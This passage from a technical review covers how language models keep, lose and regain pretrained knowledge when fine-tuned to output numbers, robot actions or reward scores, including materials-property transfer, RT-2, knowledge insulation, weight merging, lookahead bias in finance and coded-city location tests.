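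Manvi and colleagues also note that Llama 2 did better than RoBERTa with only 33 million trainable weights to RoBERTa's 125 million, and they conclude that the frozen weights supplied the knowledge. The comparison is some evidence for this, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining text. The most direct test would have been to swap the names and keep everything else fixed, but the main experiments did not include it.

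### From one property of a material to another

Another test is to fine-tune a model on one quantity and ask it for another that depends on the same facts. If training on one property of titanium dioxide improves the model's estimate of a second property, the model may be using knowledge of the compound.

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tried this with 25 language models on four tasks. In the two numerical tasks, the models had to predict a property of a compound from its chemical formula alone. One property was the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and the other was the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the material weakens an electric field inside it. In the two symbolic tasks, the models had to name a compound's crystal system, one of seven classes, and complete facts from a database, such as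 the properties or uses of a material.

Fine-tuning a model to predict either band gaps or dielectric constants often improved its predictions of the other property. Training on band gaps alone lowered GPT-4.1's root mean squared error on dielectric constants from 16 to 7.9 and Llama-3-70B's from 14 to 10. Training on dielectric constants lowered Mixtral-8x7B's band-gap error from 1.7 to 1.3 electronvolts and GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 1.4. GPT-4o's improvement is too small to be strong evidence, because the error of an unchanged GPT-4 on the same band-gap test varied by up to 9% over 18 months.

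Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the two tasks share an internal representation that links composition to properties. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned from the band gaps, which lie between 0 and 8, only to answer with small numbers. That alone could reduce its error on dielectric constants, even if its answers did not depend on the formula. Most compounds in the dataset have dielectric constants near the low end of a range from 1.5 to 100, yet some untrained models had root mean squared errors of up to 29. Swapping the formulas in the test prompts would distinguish the two explanations. If the error stayed at 7.9, the gain would not be due to knowledge of chemistry.

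Almost nothing carried over between the numerical and the symbolic tasks. Models fine-tuned on band gaps output the correct crystal system in 13% to 35% of cases, compared with 13% to 39% for the original models. Either the two kinds of task draw on different knowledge, or fine-tuning on numbers improves only a model's ability to output numbers.

The study also found little forgetting, since training on one task rarely lowered scores on the others by more than the variation between runs. However, scores on the symbolic tasks could not fall far. Guessing evenly among seven crystal systems would be right 14% of the time, and the original models completed only 2% to 6% of the database facts correctly. The open models were also trained with LoRA and a low learning rate, which usually limit forgetting. A test on facts that the original models knew well would have been more informative.

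### Objects and symbols absent from the robot data

Robot control is a harder case because the answers look nothing like ordinary text. In *RT-2*, Brohan and colleagues (2023) trained two existing vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to move a robot arm. At each step the model receives a camera image and an instruction, and outputs eight numbers: one to continue or end the task, three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

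The researchers divided the range of each continuous number into 256 equal bins. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin covers 20/256, or about 0.08 centimetres, and a movement of 2.5 centimetres to the right falls into bin 160. One of the two base models, PaLI-X, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 160 became the token "160". For the other, PaLM-E, the researchers reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary to the bins.

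During training, the researchers mixed the robot examples with the image captions and questions about pictures that the base models had learned from. Robot data made up about half the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. When the model was prompted for a robot action, the program limited its output to action tokens.

The robot data came from an office kitchen and covered a limited set of objects and skills. The researchers gave the robot instructions that depended on concepts missing from that data, such as moving an object to a particular number or icon, or to the photograph of a named celebrity. These trials meet both conditions of the cue-removal test fairly well, because the robot data never showed what the symbol or person looked like, and changing one word in the instruction changes where the arm should go while the scene stays the same. The PaLI-X version succeeded in about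 60% of these trials, compared with 17% for RT-1, an earlier robot model trained on the same robot data without a large vision-language model.

The model may have kept its knowledge of celebrities only because its fine-tuning data still included pictures and captions from the web. A comparison on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms tests this possibility. The table gives success rates in percent for PaLI-X models of two sizes.

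| Training | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 9 | – |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42 | 52 |
| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 44 | 63 |

The pretrained models did well even without web data in the second stage, so much of what they had learned survived training on motor commands alone. Mixing in web data raised the larger model's score by 11 points and the smaller one's by only 2. As with GPT-J, the low score from random weights may partly reflect too little data to train a large network, in which case the 33-point gap overstates how much knowledge contributed.

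Knowledge from the web helped the model select which object to reach for and where to put it, but it did not give the arm new motions. A model could have learned from the web what a towel is for and still be unable to fold one if the robot data contained no folding. Several later robot models, whose training did less to preserve their original abilities, lost much of their language ability.

### Values in reward models

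Preferences can survive the change of output as well as facts. A reward model, which usually scores a chatbot's answers through a scalar head, learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. With r(A) as the score of the preferred answer and r(B) as the score of the other, the usual loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are 2 and 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same loss. Training therefore fixes only the differences between answers that people compared, and those that resemble them. Where the comparisons are silent, the score depends on what the network brought from pretraining.

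*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) examined ten openly available reward models built on Llama or Gemma. It used word lists from psychology that sort terms by two broad dimensions of human values, agency (achievement and ability) and communion (warmth and fellowship). The models based on Llama consistently favoured agency, and those based on Gemma favoured communion.

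Different developers had trained these models on different data, so the gap might have come from the preference data. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from both bases, using the same preference data and procedure, and the gap remained. They traced it to the probabilities that the original language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained, assigned to the words.

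This experiment reverses the cue-removal test by keeping the input and the fine-tuning fixed and swapping the pretrained network. It shows that something specific to the base model affects the score. It does not show which feature of the base model is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, tokenizers and architecture. Scalar predictors built on different base models can therefore differ systematically on inputs that their fine-tuning data do not cover, even when those data are the same.

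### When the model may have read the answers

Even a clean cue-removal test cannot show whether the model is estimating a number or recalling it. Suppose the density model's error is lower with towns' real names than with codes. The model may be combining what it has read about a town's size, industry and buildings into an estimate, or it may be repeating the official population density, which it has also read. Removing the name would prevent both, so the error would rise in either case.

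A recalled answer is still knowledge the model kept from pretraining. But it doesn't show that the model can estimate a quantity that no document states, and accuracy that comes from recall disappears on new cases. Researchers in finance have studied this problem most closely, because it can make a useless trading strategy look profitable. They call it lookahead bias. For example, a model might "predict" the events of 2015 after training on text written in 2020.

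Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for lookahead bias by assuming that some events can't be predicted from the information in the prompt. For example, a model that reads a company's conference call from the summer of 2019 and lists a pandemic among its risks has very probably used later text. They found this bias when language models predicted companies' risk factors from these calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

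One remedy is to change the text. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "entity neutering", in which a language model repeatedly removes identifying details from a document until little is left to link it to a particular company or event. This extends the coded version of the density test and has the same weakness. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that found models can recognize a company from context even after someone has masked its name. Thorough removal also deletes cues that the model could have used legitimately.

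The opposite approach keeps the identifying cue and removes the evidence. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tests models that read central-bank statements by giving them only a date and asking for an outcome reported only in later text. A correct answer suggests that the model memorized the outcome, but comparing its score with random guessing can mislead. If a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged at most meetings, a model that always answers "unchanged" will usually be right without having memorized any outcomes.

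The other main remedy is to use a model whose pretraining text ends before the events in question. A developer's stated cutoff date is not always reliable. *Reading or Remembering?* searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 and found that documents from the US central bank's rate-setting committee ended on 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. This error was harmless because the model was trained on fewer of these documents than expected. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that any search tool that supplies documents to the model needs a cutoff too.

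In *NoLBERT*, Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained a model of this type, an encoder with 109 million weights, only on text from 1976 to 1995. The narrow period also limits what they call lookback bias, in which a model mixes the meanings a word had in different eras.

*NoLBERT Calls It* (2026) used this encoder to forecast whether a company's executives would say a given word on their next earnings call, the regular conference call about the company's results. The prediction market Kalshi sells contracts on such outcomes. The study's version of the encoder, NoLBERT-Calls, had been trained further on earnings calls up to 2023, so it was no longer confined to text from before 1996. The forecasting system processed a company's two previous calls with the encoder and combined the result with the record of how often the word had come up.

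On 70,231 contracts from 2025 and 2026, the system improved the Brier score by 2.7% over a forecast from the record alone. Encoders pretrained on modern financial and web text did about equally well, so modern pretraining gave no visible advantage on these later calls. It did appear to help on earlier calls. Testing the encoders on years they had already read inflated the results for FinBERT-Calls, a version of an encoder pretrained on modern financial text, 5.5 times as much as those for NoLBERT-Calls. The ratio doesn't give the size of either inflation. For example, if the inflation were 0.2% for NoLBERT-Calls, it would be 1.1% for FinBERT-Calls. But it shows that the choice of pretraining text can change how good a backtest looks without improving real forecasts.

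A dated model may also understand text less well, so comparing it with a model trained on later text doesn't always show whether lookahead bias explains a difference in their predictions. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) compares an encoder whose pretraining data ended in December 1999 with RoBERTa and Llama-2, which were both trained on text published after much of the news in the test. The dated model completed a sentence about what IBM makes with "money". If it predicted share returns less well than the other two, the cause could be their lookahead bias or its poor comprehension.

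Of the five cases above, the robot experiments are the least vulnerable to this objection. No web page contained the motor commands for a particular arm in a particular kitchen, and what the model could have read, such as what a celebrity looks like, is the knowledge being tested. The result for reward models is also safe, because it concerns differences between scores rather than their accuracy, so there were no correct answers for the model to have read beforehand.

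In the tests on tables, places and materials, the answers may have been in the model's pretraining data. Dinh and colleagues took their named tables from a public collection, and correct column names could help a model recognize a dataset it had read about. Shuffled names identify the dataset nearly as well, so recognition is less likely to explain a difference between the results with correct and shuffled names. Venugopal and colleagues took band gaps and dielectric constants from the Materials Project, a public database, and held back a fifth of the existing records for testing. The values for those compounds could also have been in the pretraining data. A safer test would use compounds whose properties nobody had published before the model's training cutoff.

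For the density model, the true figures come from public maps and censuses. Manvi and colleagues converted them to a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, with equal numbers of places at each step, so no document would have listed 9.0 as the answer for Sixth Avenue. GPT-3.5 had to learn the conversion during fine-tuning, but it could still have remembered the published densities and converted those. Testing on figures from after the model's training cutoff helps less here than in finance, because a town's density changes so little from year to year that an old figure is still a good answer. A better way to separate memory from estimation would be to test the model on quantities that no one had measured before, such as the results of a new household survey in villages with no earlier figures.

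## When training on numbers destroys language ability, and what can be recovered

The experiments in the last section scored only the numbers that models produced. When researchers also gave retrained models ordinary language tests, scores had often fallen sharply, in some robot models almost to zero. Palit and colleagues pointed out that a lower score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model just can't retrieve it. The difference matters because an engineer has to teach lost knowledge again, whereas a little training might restore access to knowledge that is still there.

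### Training BERT on arithmetic

*Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency* (Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan, 2023) gives an early measurement of the damage. The researchers continued training BERT, a text-only model, on arithmetic problems, then tested it on nine English tasks from GLUE, a standard collection. Scores fell on eight of them. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the nine.

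| Task | Possible answers | Original BERT | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? (MNLI) | 3 | 83.9 | 32.7 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 2 | 90.6 | 50.5 |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 2 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 2 | 86.8 | 70.3 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 2 | 91.6 | 88.1 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 2 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

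The damage was very uneven. The retrained model did no better than guessing on the first three tasks, but still judged film reviews nearly as well as before. The unchanged pronoun score means little, because BERT was close to guessing on that task even before retraining.

Sharma and colleagues attributed the losses to overlap between the weights that different tasks depend on. They measured each weight's importance with Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes with that weight. They found that three of the language tasks depended, to varying degrees, on the 800 weights most important for arithmetic. This fits the earlier argument about interference between gradients, but the three tasks did not include MNLI, where accuracy fell the most.

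To prevent the damage, they used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ Σ ½ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ is its Fisher information on Wikipedia text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight 0.1 from its original value adds 0.5λ to the penalty if Fᵢ is 100 but 0.005λ if Fᵢ is 1, so training mostly changes weights that matter little for ordinary text.

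With this penalty and an added loss for numerical error, BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI and solved 98.0% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 95.7% without the penalty. An earlier model, GenBERT, had kept its MNLI score at 83.0% because its training included a million synthetic text examples. BERT could therefore learn arithmetic without losing its language ability.

### Scores near zero in robot models

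RT-2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-language model fine-tuned to control a robot. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained two vision-language models from Alibaba's Qwen family on robot data and tracked their scores on general questions about images. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a named object appears in a picture, Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before the robot training and 0.04% after it.

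The score of 0.04% probably means that the model had stopped producing anything the scoring program could read as an answer. A model that couldn't recognize objects but still answered "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50%. To get nearly every question wrong with a yes or a no, it would have to recognize the objects and then give the opposite answer. In the paper's main experiments, a separate network generates the movements, so the training loss doesn't penalize the backbone for losing the ability to produce words.

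A researcher could check this without retraining by taking whichever of the tokens "yes" and "no" has the higher probability as the model's answer. Accuracy well above 50% would show that recognition had survived. Accuracy near 50% would be inconclusive, because the old token head might no longer fit the changed hidden states.

Yu and colleagues also mixed the robot data in equal parts with general questions about images, and the scores still declined. RT-2 benefited from web data in its second stage of training, but those results concern what the robot did. They don't show how well the model could still answer questions, so they may not conflict with the decline that Yu and colleagues found.

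*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider set of tests on several publicly released robot models, and the table shows some of the scores. OpenVLA is a version of the vision-language model Prismatic that was trained to control robots. The training data for MolmoAct and π0.5 also included general images and text.

| Model | Text in photos (TextVQA) | Charts (ChartQA) | Science diagrams (AI2D) | General questions, English (MMBench) | General questions, Chinese (MMBench) |
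|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 42.5 | 16.7 | 54.6 | 66.2 | 55.7 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.0 |
| MolmoAct | 57.5 | 55.9 | 2.0 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| π0.5 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Several of these zeros can't mean that the model no longer understands pictures. The two MMBench columns use the same questions in English and Chinese, and OpenVLA scored 0 in English but 43.0 in Chinese. If the Chinese figure is correct, the model could still interpret many of the pictures. MolmoAct answered more than half the chart questions correctly but only 2% of the science diagram questions. The diagram questions are multiple-choice, so guessing among four options would have scored about 25%. In both cases, the model probably failed to answer in the form the test required.

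π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, did poorly in every column, but its outputs suggest that it could still recognize some objects. When Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, asked it to describe robot scenes, it returned fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" instead of sentences. These fit the scenes, so at least some of the connection between images and words had survived.

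### Shielding the backbone from a new action network

Much of the research on preventing this damage concerns the π family of models. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, trace how its design changed. The first version, π0, attached a new network called an action expert to PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. The action expert produces movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it into a movement over a few steps. In training, the expert receives a mixture of a real movement a and noise ω,

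mixture = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ lies between 0 and 1, and it learns to predict the difference ω − a. If a joint should move by 10 units, the noise is 2 and τ is 0.5, the expert receives 6 and should output −8. At run time, it uses such predictions to move step by step from pure noise to a usable movement.

Like a new scalar head, the action expert starts with random weights, and in π0 its large early errors also change the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows a robot controlled by π0 picking up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

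Freezing the backbone would protect it completely, but robots with a frozen backbone performed very badly, scoring 0% on folding shirts. PaliGemma's pretraining included no robot data, and its hidden states evidently lacked information that the action expert needed. Driess and colleagues therefore used a method they call knowledge insulation, which keeps training the backbone but blocks the action expert's error signal from reaching it.

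The block is in the attention layers, the only place where the two networks interact. In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to get a set of weights, then adds up the values using those weights. For the action expert's tokens (a) and the backbone's tokens (b), the modified formulas are

scores = [Qₐ · sg(K_b)ᵀ, Qₐ · Kₐᵀ]

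output = P_ab · sg(V_b) + Pₐₐ · Vₐ

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and P_ab and Pₐₐ are the attention weights that softmax computes from the scores. The stop-gradient operator sg leaves its input unchanged when the network makes a prediction, but the training program treats the result as a constant when it computes gradients. The action expert can therefore read everything in the backbone's keys and values and learn which tokens to weight most, but its errors can't change the backbone.

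Without another training signal, the backbone would effectively be frozen, so the researchers also train it to predict the same movements as discrete tokens, using its pretrained token head and cross-entropy loss. A tokenizer called FAST produces these tokens by separating a stretch of movement into slow and fast components, rounding them, and merging common combinations. Neither network can attend to the other's version of the movement, because it could then copy much of the answer. At run time the robot uses only the action expert, which is faster. π0 can update its movements ten times a second, while a version that outputs FAST tokens can update them only 1.3 times a second.

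The evidence for knowledge insulation comes mostly from how well robots follow instructions. When the training data came only from robots, blocking the gradient improved instruction following. When the data also included captions and questions about images, a version without the block followed instructions well too, so the two safeguards can partly replace each other. The extra token loss adds about 20% to the computation for training, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, so the insulated model still took much less computation to train.

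A model can keep its ability to follow instructions while losing most of its ability to answer questions in words, as π0.5 did. Its developers trained it first on discrete tokens and added the action expert in a second phase. Stulp and colleagues write that this approach preserved its ability to follow language, but it answered only 10% of the TextVQA questions correctly in tests by Hancock and colleagues.

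### Describing movements in words

Hancock and colleagues avoided adding an action network. Their method, VLM2VLA, has a vision-language model write its movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres. Gemini, a Google model, first divided existing robot recordings into short steps and labelled each one with a subtask, a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and the exact movements. The trained model writes these in the same order:

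p(movements, plan, subtask) = p(subtask) · p(plan | subtask) · p(movements | plan, subtask)

Every factor also depends on the camera image, and the subtask depends on the user's instruction. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on this text with LoRA. They argued that LoRA's small changes would be enough because the new training data resembled what the model already knew. Before any robot training, Gemma gave movements described in ordinary words a much higher probability than the same movements encoded in rarely used tokens.

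VLM2VLA kept most of Gemma's ability to answer questions. Its scores fell from 68.9 to 64.9 on text in photos and from 78.5 to 74.0 on science diagrams, but rose from 55.1 to 58.3 on charts. To test whether the wording was responsible, Hancock and colleagues trained a second version in which Gemma's ten least likely tokens replaced the digits 0 to 9. This version scored almost the same on photos and diagrams (64.2 and 74.1) but much lower on charts (41.8). Writing the digits normally was therefore not the main reason the model kept its ability, which they attribute mostly to LoRA.

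That is plausible, but the comparison with OpenVLA doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA, because OpenVLA also has a different base model and was trained on much more robot data. Both versions of VLM2VLA also wrote subtasks and plans in ordinary English, so their training still included full sentences. Training all of Gemma's weights on the same data would show how much LoRA contributed.

### Keeping a frozen copy

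Yu and colleagues kept two copies of the same vision-language model, one frozen and one trainable. Both receive the image and the instruction, and the trainable copy also receives the positions of the robot's joints. At each layer, the trainable copy attends to its own tokens and to those of the frozen copy:

K = [sg(K_frozen), K_trained]

V = [sg(V_frozen), V_trained]

The frozen copy attends only to itself. A separate flow-matching network then turns the trainable copy's hidden states into movements.

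The frozen copy keeps all its knowledge, but the trainable copy may use little of it. The design also needs more memory and computation because the robot has to run both copies.

### Limiting how far each part moves

Some parts of a model may need more protection than others. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of small robot models to see which ones had to change. The models had two image encoders: DINOv2, which mainly captures shape and depth, and SigLIP, whose features match images with text. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, MiniVLA-OFT with no parts frozen succeeded in 13.5% of familiar tasks and 8.9% of tasks with new objects or surroundings. Freezing only DINOv2 raised these figures to 30.5% and 33.6%, while freezing the language layers reduced them to 0% and 1.2%.

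The language layers therefore had to change for the robot to work, while the first image encoder did better without further training. MAPS turns this into a gradual rule. It orders the layers from DINOv2 through SigLIP to the language model and gives layer k of n a strength of

λₖ = λ_max(1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

With five layers and a maximum of 0.5, the strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. If a training step increases a layer's distance from its pretrained weights, MAPS can undo part of the increase. For example, if the distance grows from 1.00 to 1.25, MAPS reduces it to 1.125 with a strength of 0.5 and leaves it at 1.25 with a strength of 0. MAPS makes this correction only when the gradient indicates that moving back towards the pretrained weights would also reduce the error on the robot task.

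MAPS is designed to help robots handle unfamiliar situations, and its main tests measure robot success rather than answers to questions. The rule also protects the language layers least, so it is poorly suited to an engineer who wants the model to keep writing sentences.

### Whether preserving language improved the robots

A model that can still answer questions may not use that knowledge well when it controls a robot. One task in the VLM2VLA experiments was to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. The version that wrote ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, and the version that wrote rare tokens succeeded in 30%, although both had kept most of their ability to answer questions about images. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the second model had trouble connecting its knowledge to the unfamiliar tokens.

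A robot didn't need that ability for familiar tasks either. OpenVLA scored zero on most of the question tests but was the best model at picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate, probably because it had trained on far more robot data. VLM2VLA did better on tasks that depended on knowledge from pretraining, such as following instructions in Hindi, Mandarin or Spanish. But it took a median of 6.1 seconds to write out each set of movements, and it handled only changes in the hand's position, not its rotation.

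Yu and colleagues' comparison is more controlled because they also tested a version of their two-copy system with both copies trainable. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, on four simulated tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel.

| Design | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|
| One trainable model | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Two trainable copies | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| One trainable copy, one frozen | 58.4 | 64.5 |

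With Qwen3-VL, the full system did 9.3 points better than a single model. Adding a second trainable copy accounts for 3.6 points of that gain, and freezing that copy accounts for the other 5.7. With Qwen2.5-VL, the second copy helped only when it was frozen. Each average comes from 480 trials, so chance would typically move it by about two points, and repeating the training could change it further. The results support keeping the original weights available, but the tasks involve only simple objects and don't show which knowledge helped.

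The benefit of MAPS varied widely between models. On the SimplerEnv tasks with new objects or surroundings, it raised MiniVLA-OFT's success rate from 8.9% to 35.8%, only slightly more than freezing DINOv2 had achieved. Two other models improved from 8.7% to 17.1% and from 32.9% to 34.4%. On a real robot arm, the average success rate with altered objects rose to 52.5%. The paper reports a baseline of 22.5%, but the four baseline task scores average 25%. Both baseline figures are imprecise because each task had only ten trials.

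Knowledge insulation improved both performance and instruction following in the real-world tests by Driess and colleagues. One test required the robot to find a named object and put it in a drawer, in a room that the training data didn't include. Including captions and questions in the training data was particularly important for performance on new objects. But the insulated model also learned faster than π0, so some of its advantage may come from better training rather than preserved knowledge. On a simulated set of longer tasks, it scored lower than a version of OpenVLA (85.8% versus 94.5%).

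### Restoring language by merging weights

These safeguards have to be in place before or during training. Aissi and colleagues instead tried to repair models that had already lost most of their language ability. They combined the weights of a robot model with those of PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which it came. For each layer, they computed the change that robot training had made:

Δ = W_robot − W_original

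They then split each change into components by singular-value decomposition (SVD):

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, component k measures how strongly x points in direction vₖ, multiplies the result by σₖ, and adds that amount of the vector uₖ to the layer's output. For example, if the measurement is 0.5 and σₖ is 4, the component adds 2uₖ. The components are ordered from largest σ to smallest.

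The merged layer starts from the original weights and adds back an adjustable share αₖ of each component:

W_merged = W_original + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

The layer matches PaliGemma's if every α is 0 and the robot model's if every α is 1. With an α of 0.25, the component in the example adds 0.5uₖ instead of 2uₖ. The two sets of weights and the components stay fixed, so training adjusts only the coefficients, about 380,000 of them in a model with roughly three billion weights.

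In this training, two of the four loss terms measure errors in captions and movements, and the other two are KL divergences that keep the merged model's outputs close to those of PaliGemma and the robot model. PaliGemma generated the captions from scenes in LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and the robot model generated the movements. The researchers then tested the merged models on VQAv2, a set of questions about ordinary photographs, and on three groups of LIBERO tasks. The table gives scores in percent, with task success averaged over the three groups.

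| Model | Questions about photographs | Robot success |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, plain average | 21.7 | 0 |
| PaliGemma and π0-FAST, one coefficient per component | 28.9 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 4.3 |
| PaliGemma and π0.5, one coefficient per component | 48.7 | 90.2 |

The last merge recovered most of the ability π0.5 had lost on photographs, with almost no loss of success on robot tasks. Recovery was only partial for π0-FAST, which uses one token head for both words and movements. Recovery was also weaker on questions about robot scenes. On questions about the state of an object, the original model scored 44.4%, π0.5 scored 8.8%, and the merged model scored 32.3%.

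The robot's movements depended on many small components of the change. When the researchers kept only the 16 largest components in each layer, captions were about as good as with the full set, but the robot never succeeded. It succeeded 64% of the time with 256 components and more than 90% with 1,024. Aissi and colleagues conclude that a few large components contain what matters for language. A simpler explanation may be that keeping only 16 components removes nearly all of the remaining difference from PaliGemma, so the captions should be close to PaliGemma's.

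The experiment shows that one set of weights can support both language and movement, and that most of the change needed for movement can coexist with language. But the merged model contains PaliGemma's original weights, so it could answer questions even if robot training had completely erased that ability from π0.5. To test whether π0.5 still held the knowledge, the researchers would have to repair it without using the original weights.

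This limit may not matter to an engineer who has kept the original model. But the training data for the coefficients came from the same simulated collection as the robot tests, and the researchers didn't try the merged models on a real robot. Robot success was similar before and after merging, which suggests that answering questions better helps little with familiar tasks.

### Relearning as a test of the trained model

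Retraining a damaged model without restoring its old weights tests more directly what it still retains. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes such a test, though for lost robot skills rather than lost language ability. π0 learned a series of LIBERO tasks one after another. While learning each new task, it also trained on only ten stored moments from each earlier one, about 0.2% of the data, and its success on the earlier tasks fell sharply.

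After training on the next task, they retrained the backbone on the full data for the earlier task and counted the steps it needed to regain its best success rate. The table gives that number as a percentage of the steps needed the first time. BC-Transformer is a small robot model without pretraining.

| Group of tasks | π0 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangements | 6.6 | 136 |
| Different objects | 6.7 | 180 |
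| Different goals | 6.2 | 33 |
| Long and varied tasks | 10.5 | 187 |

If π0 had first needed 10,000 steps to learn a task, it would have needed about 620 to 1,050 to relearn it. The researchers conclude that π0 still held much of what it seemed to have forgotten, but there are two other possible explanations for the fast relearning.

First, π0 had practised an additional task by the time it relearned the old one. The tasks within a group are similar, so this practice could make any task in the group quicker to learn, even one the model had never seen. The experiment therefore needs a control model with the same training history except for the task being tested. To test memory of task 5, for example, one model would learn tasks 1 to 6 and the control would learn tasks 1 to 4 and then 6. Both would then train on task 5, and only the difference in their speed would be evidence that the first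 model remembered it.

Second, BC-Transformer differs from π0 in size and architecture as well as pretraining. A closer comparison would use the version of π0 that the same researchers trained from random weights for another experiment. With 1,000 stored moments per task, that version forgot almost nothing, like the pretrained models, but its average success rate was only 66%, compared with their 86% to 90%. In that setting, pretraining made π0 much better at learning the tasks but wasn't needed to prevent forgetting.

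To locate the damage, the study also swapped parts between versions of π0 from before and after training on the new task. Combining the newer backbone with the older action network reduced success on the old task more than the reverse combination did, so the researchers identify the backbone as the main source of forgetting. The swap can show which part changed, but not whether that part lost the knowledge, because the older action network had been trained on the older backbone's hidden states. If training on the new task had rearranged the information in the backbone without removing any, the robot would still fail.

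A relearning test for language would also need a control. A researcher could train a damaged robot model on 500 questions about kitchen scenes, none of which mention animals, and then ask it about animals. The control would be a network with the same architecture and robot training but no pretraining on images and text. If the damaged model can name animals again and the control can't, the damaged model's knowledge of animals survived the robot training. If neither can, the knowledge may be gone, or 500 questions may be too few to restore access to it.

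## Whether a model can put into words what it learned from numbers

The language tests in the last section measured what a model could still say after training on numbers. Another test is whether it can put into words something new that it learned from that training. Suppose an engineer adds a town to the density model's training data under the code name "Place 417", always with a number as the answer, and later asks in words which country Place 417 is in. If the training data never named the country and the model still answers correctly, it can also use what it learned by predicting numbers when it writes sentences.

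A model can answer a question about Place 417 correctly only if it uses some shared internal structure for both numbers and words. Ordinary questions about Lyon can't show this, because a model can describe the city fluently even if its density predictions don't depend on the name.

### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned the model to state the distance and compass direction between each coded city and known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not infer a coded city's location from a nearby one. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, to prevent exact matches with figures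 the model had memorized.

Each coded place had 5,000 training examples, covering 500 known cities with two kinds of question and five phrasings. Comparisons among the coded places brought the total to 5,045 per place, and the model trained on each example once. For distant cities absent from the training data, the model's distance estimates were off by 283 kilometres on average.

The researchers then asked the model questions in words about the coded places. Across ten fine-tuned versions, the model named the right city 56% of the time. When they asked for a common local food and offered the right answer alongside four wrong ones from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

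A model might say "Paris" only because Paris is famous, so for open questions the baseline was how often the fine-tuned model gave the same answer when asked about a randomly chosen coded place. A model that always named one of the five cities would average 20% on this baseline, whichever it named most. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines. A model given up to 200 training examples in its prompt, instead of being fine-tuned on them, did no better than the baseline, so the fine-tuned models probably identified the cities during training and not when they received the question.

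Two details of the design made the task easier. The instructions in every prompt stated that the codes stood for real cities, so the model didn't have to discover this. About half the training examples also asked for directions, and their answers were words such as "North", so the experiment isn't a pure case of learning from numbers.

### What the distances determine

The distance from one known city places the coded city somewhere on a circle. Let x and c be arrows of length one from the centre of the Earth towards the coded city and the known city, d the distance between them along the surface, and R the Earth's radius. Then

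x · c = cos(d / R)

This equation describes a plane, which cuts the globe in a circle. A second distance gives a second plane. The two planes meet in a line, which crosses the globe's surface at two points at most.

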